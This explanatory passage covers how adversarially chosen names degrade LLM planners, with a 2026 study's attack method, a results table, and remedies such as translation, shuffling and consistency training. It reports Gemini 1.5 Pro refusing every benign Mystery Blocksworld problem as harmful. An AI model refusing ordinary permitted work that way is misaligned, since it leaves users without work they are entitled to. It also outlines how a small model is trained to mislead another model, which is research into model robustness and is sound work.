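Names chosen to cause failures may be harder for a planner than random ones. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to invent names that make a larger model fail. They rewarded the small model when the larger model's plan didn't work, and used a symbolic solver to check that each renamed task was still solvable. The table shows the share of tasks that two reasoning models solved when they had to write the whole plan in one attempt.

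| Task | Model | Original names | Random English words | Names chosen to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| | o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Go to an object | DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| | o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Blocksworld | DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| | o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |

The training used a third model, DeepSeek-V3.2, so the misleading names aren't specific to one system. Success with random names is therefore weak evidence that a model would succeed whatever names are used, just as a planner's typical score is a poor guide to its score with the worst ordering. Both models date from 2025, however, and stronger ones may not be as easy to mislead.

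Letting the model act one step at a time and see the results helped a great deal in the simplest task, where DeepSeek-R1 still succeeded 92% of the time with the misleading names. When it instead wrote code for a solver, its success at unlocking the door still fell from 98% to 3%. The names don't affect the solver itself, but the model first has to describe the task to it correctly.

Relying on names is reasonable when instructions are incomplete, since someone who reads "unlock" learns something the instructions may not mention. In these tests, however, the description states every condition and effect, so the names add no information and a model that relies on them is making a mistake.

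### Lower competence or a changed preference

An agent that chooses differently when a problem is re-encoded may have failed to work out what its actions would do, or may have worked this out correctly and preferred a different result. Nearly all the planning tests measure only competence, because they set one goal and count the plans that reach it.

The kinds of failure are some evidence that re-encoding made the models less competent rather than changing their goals. Debnath and colleagues found that Qwen never refused a task, and that the additional failures came from badly written actions and actions whose conditions didn't hold. An agent that had only changed its goal should still produce plans that can be carried out. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview problems with random names, it wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible, compared with none in plain Blocksworld.

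Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer any of the Mystery Blocksworld problems, on the grounds that doing so would be harmful. The problems are still about stacking blocks, so the renaming changed whether the model would answer. The refusal may have begun with a misunderstanding, if the model took "attack" literally. It would be better evidence of a preference about words if the model had first explained that "attack" meant picking up a block.

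Another test is to have the model translate the problem first. Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to guess the ordinary meaning of each misleading name from the task description. It got most of them right, and it planned well when they rewrote the tasks with its translations. It evidently could both translate the names and plan, but it didn't combine these abilities when it planned directly. GPT-4, an earlier model, improved much less. When Valmeekam and colleagues put the correct translation in the prompt, GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the Mystery problems, compared with about 35% in plain Blocksworld.

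Choices with no single correct answer, such as the epidemic problem, need a different experiment. A researcher could give a model the two versions in separate conversations, then repeat the test in new conversations where the model must first state how many people could live and die under each program, and with what probability. If the model states these correctly and the difference between the wordings disappears, it had failed to use information it could work out, like the people who chose the better pair of bets once someone had done the addition. If it states them correctly and its choices still differ, the wording has probably changed its preference.

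An experiment on whether rewording a problem changes a language model's answer needs new stories, because the model may have read about the epidemic problem and know the expected answer. The researcher should also tell the model that a coin toss decided the wording, so that the wording isn't evidence.

A planning test could also measure preferences directly if it offered two goals worth different amounts. Suppose a model plans for a robot that can deliver a package worth 10 or one worth 5, and both deliveries are equally easy. If the model plans to deliver the package worth 10 under the original names but makes an invalid plan under the new ones, it has probably become less competent. If it instead makes a valid plan to deliver the package worth 5, that would suggest its preference has changed, unless it mixed up the two packages. Asking the model which package is worth more would help to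 rule that out.

### Making answers consistent

DeepSeek-R1's success with its own translations suggests having a model rewrite each problem in ordinary terms before solving it. This remedy works only if different encodings lead to equally good translations.

One can also average over encodings. Suppose a model picks option A 70% of the time when A comes first and 50% when B comes first. If a program always shuffles the two options randomly before asking, the model picks A 60% of the time, whatever order the user chose. Five options have 120 possible orders, but a single random shuffle is still enough to make the probabilities independent of the original order. Shuffling does not make the model better at choosing.

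Consistency training instead changes the model itself. It uses pairs of prompts, x and x′, that should get the same answer, and penalizes the model for answering them differently. A typical objective is

error on the task + λ × difference between the answers to x and x′,

where λ sets how much consistency matters. If the prompts list the options in different orders, the trainer has to translate the answers before comparing them, as in the definition of representation invariance. The first term is necessary because a model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly consistent.

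Whoever chooses the pairs decides which encodings count as equivalent. If one pair matches a doctor who says "80% survive" with one who says "20% die", training may teach the model to ignore a useful hint in the doctor's wording about the usual death rate. A model trained only on random names might still fail when somebody picks names to mislead it, so a name generator like Obadinma and Zhu's could supply harder pairs.
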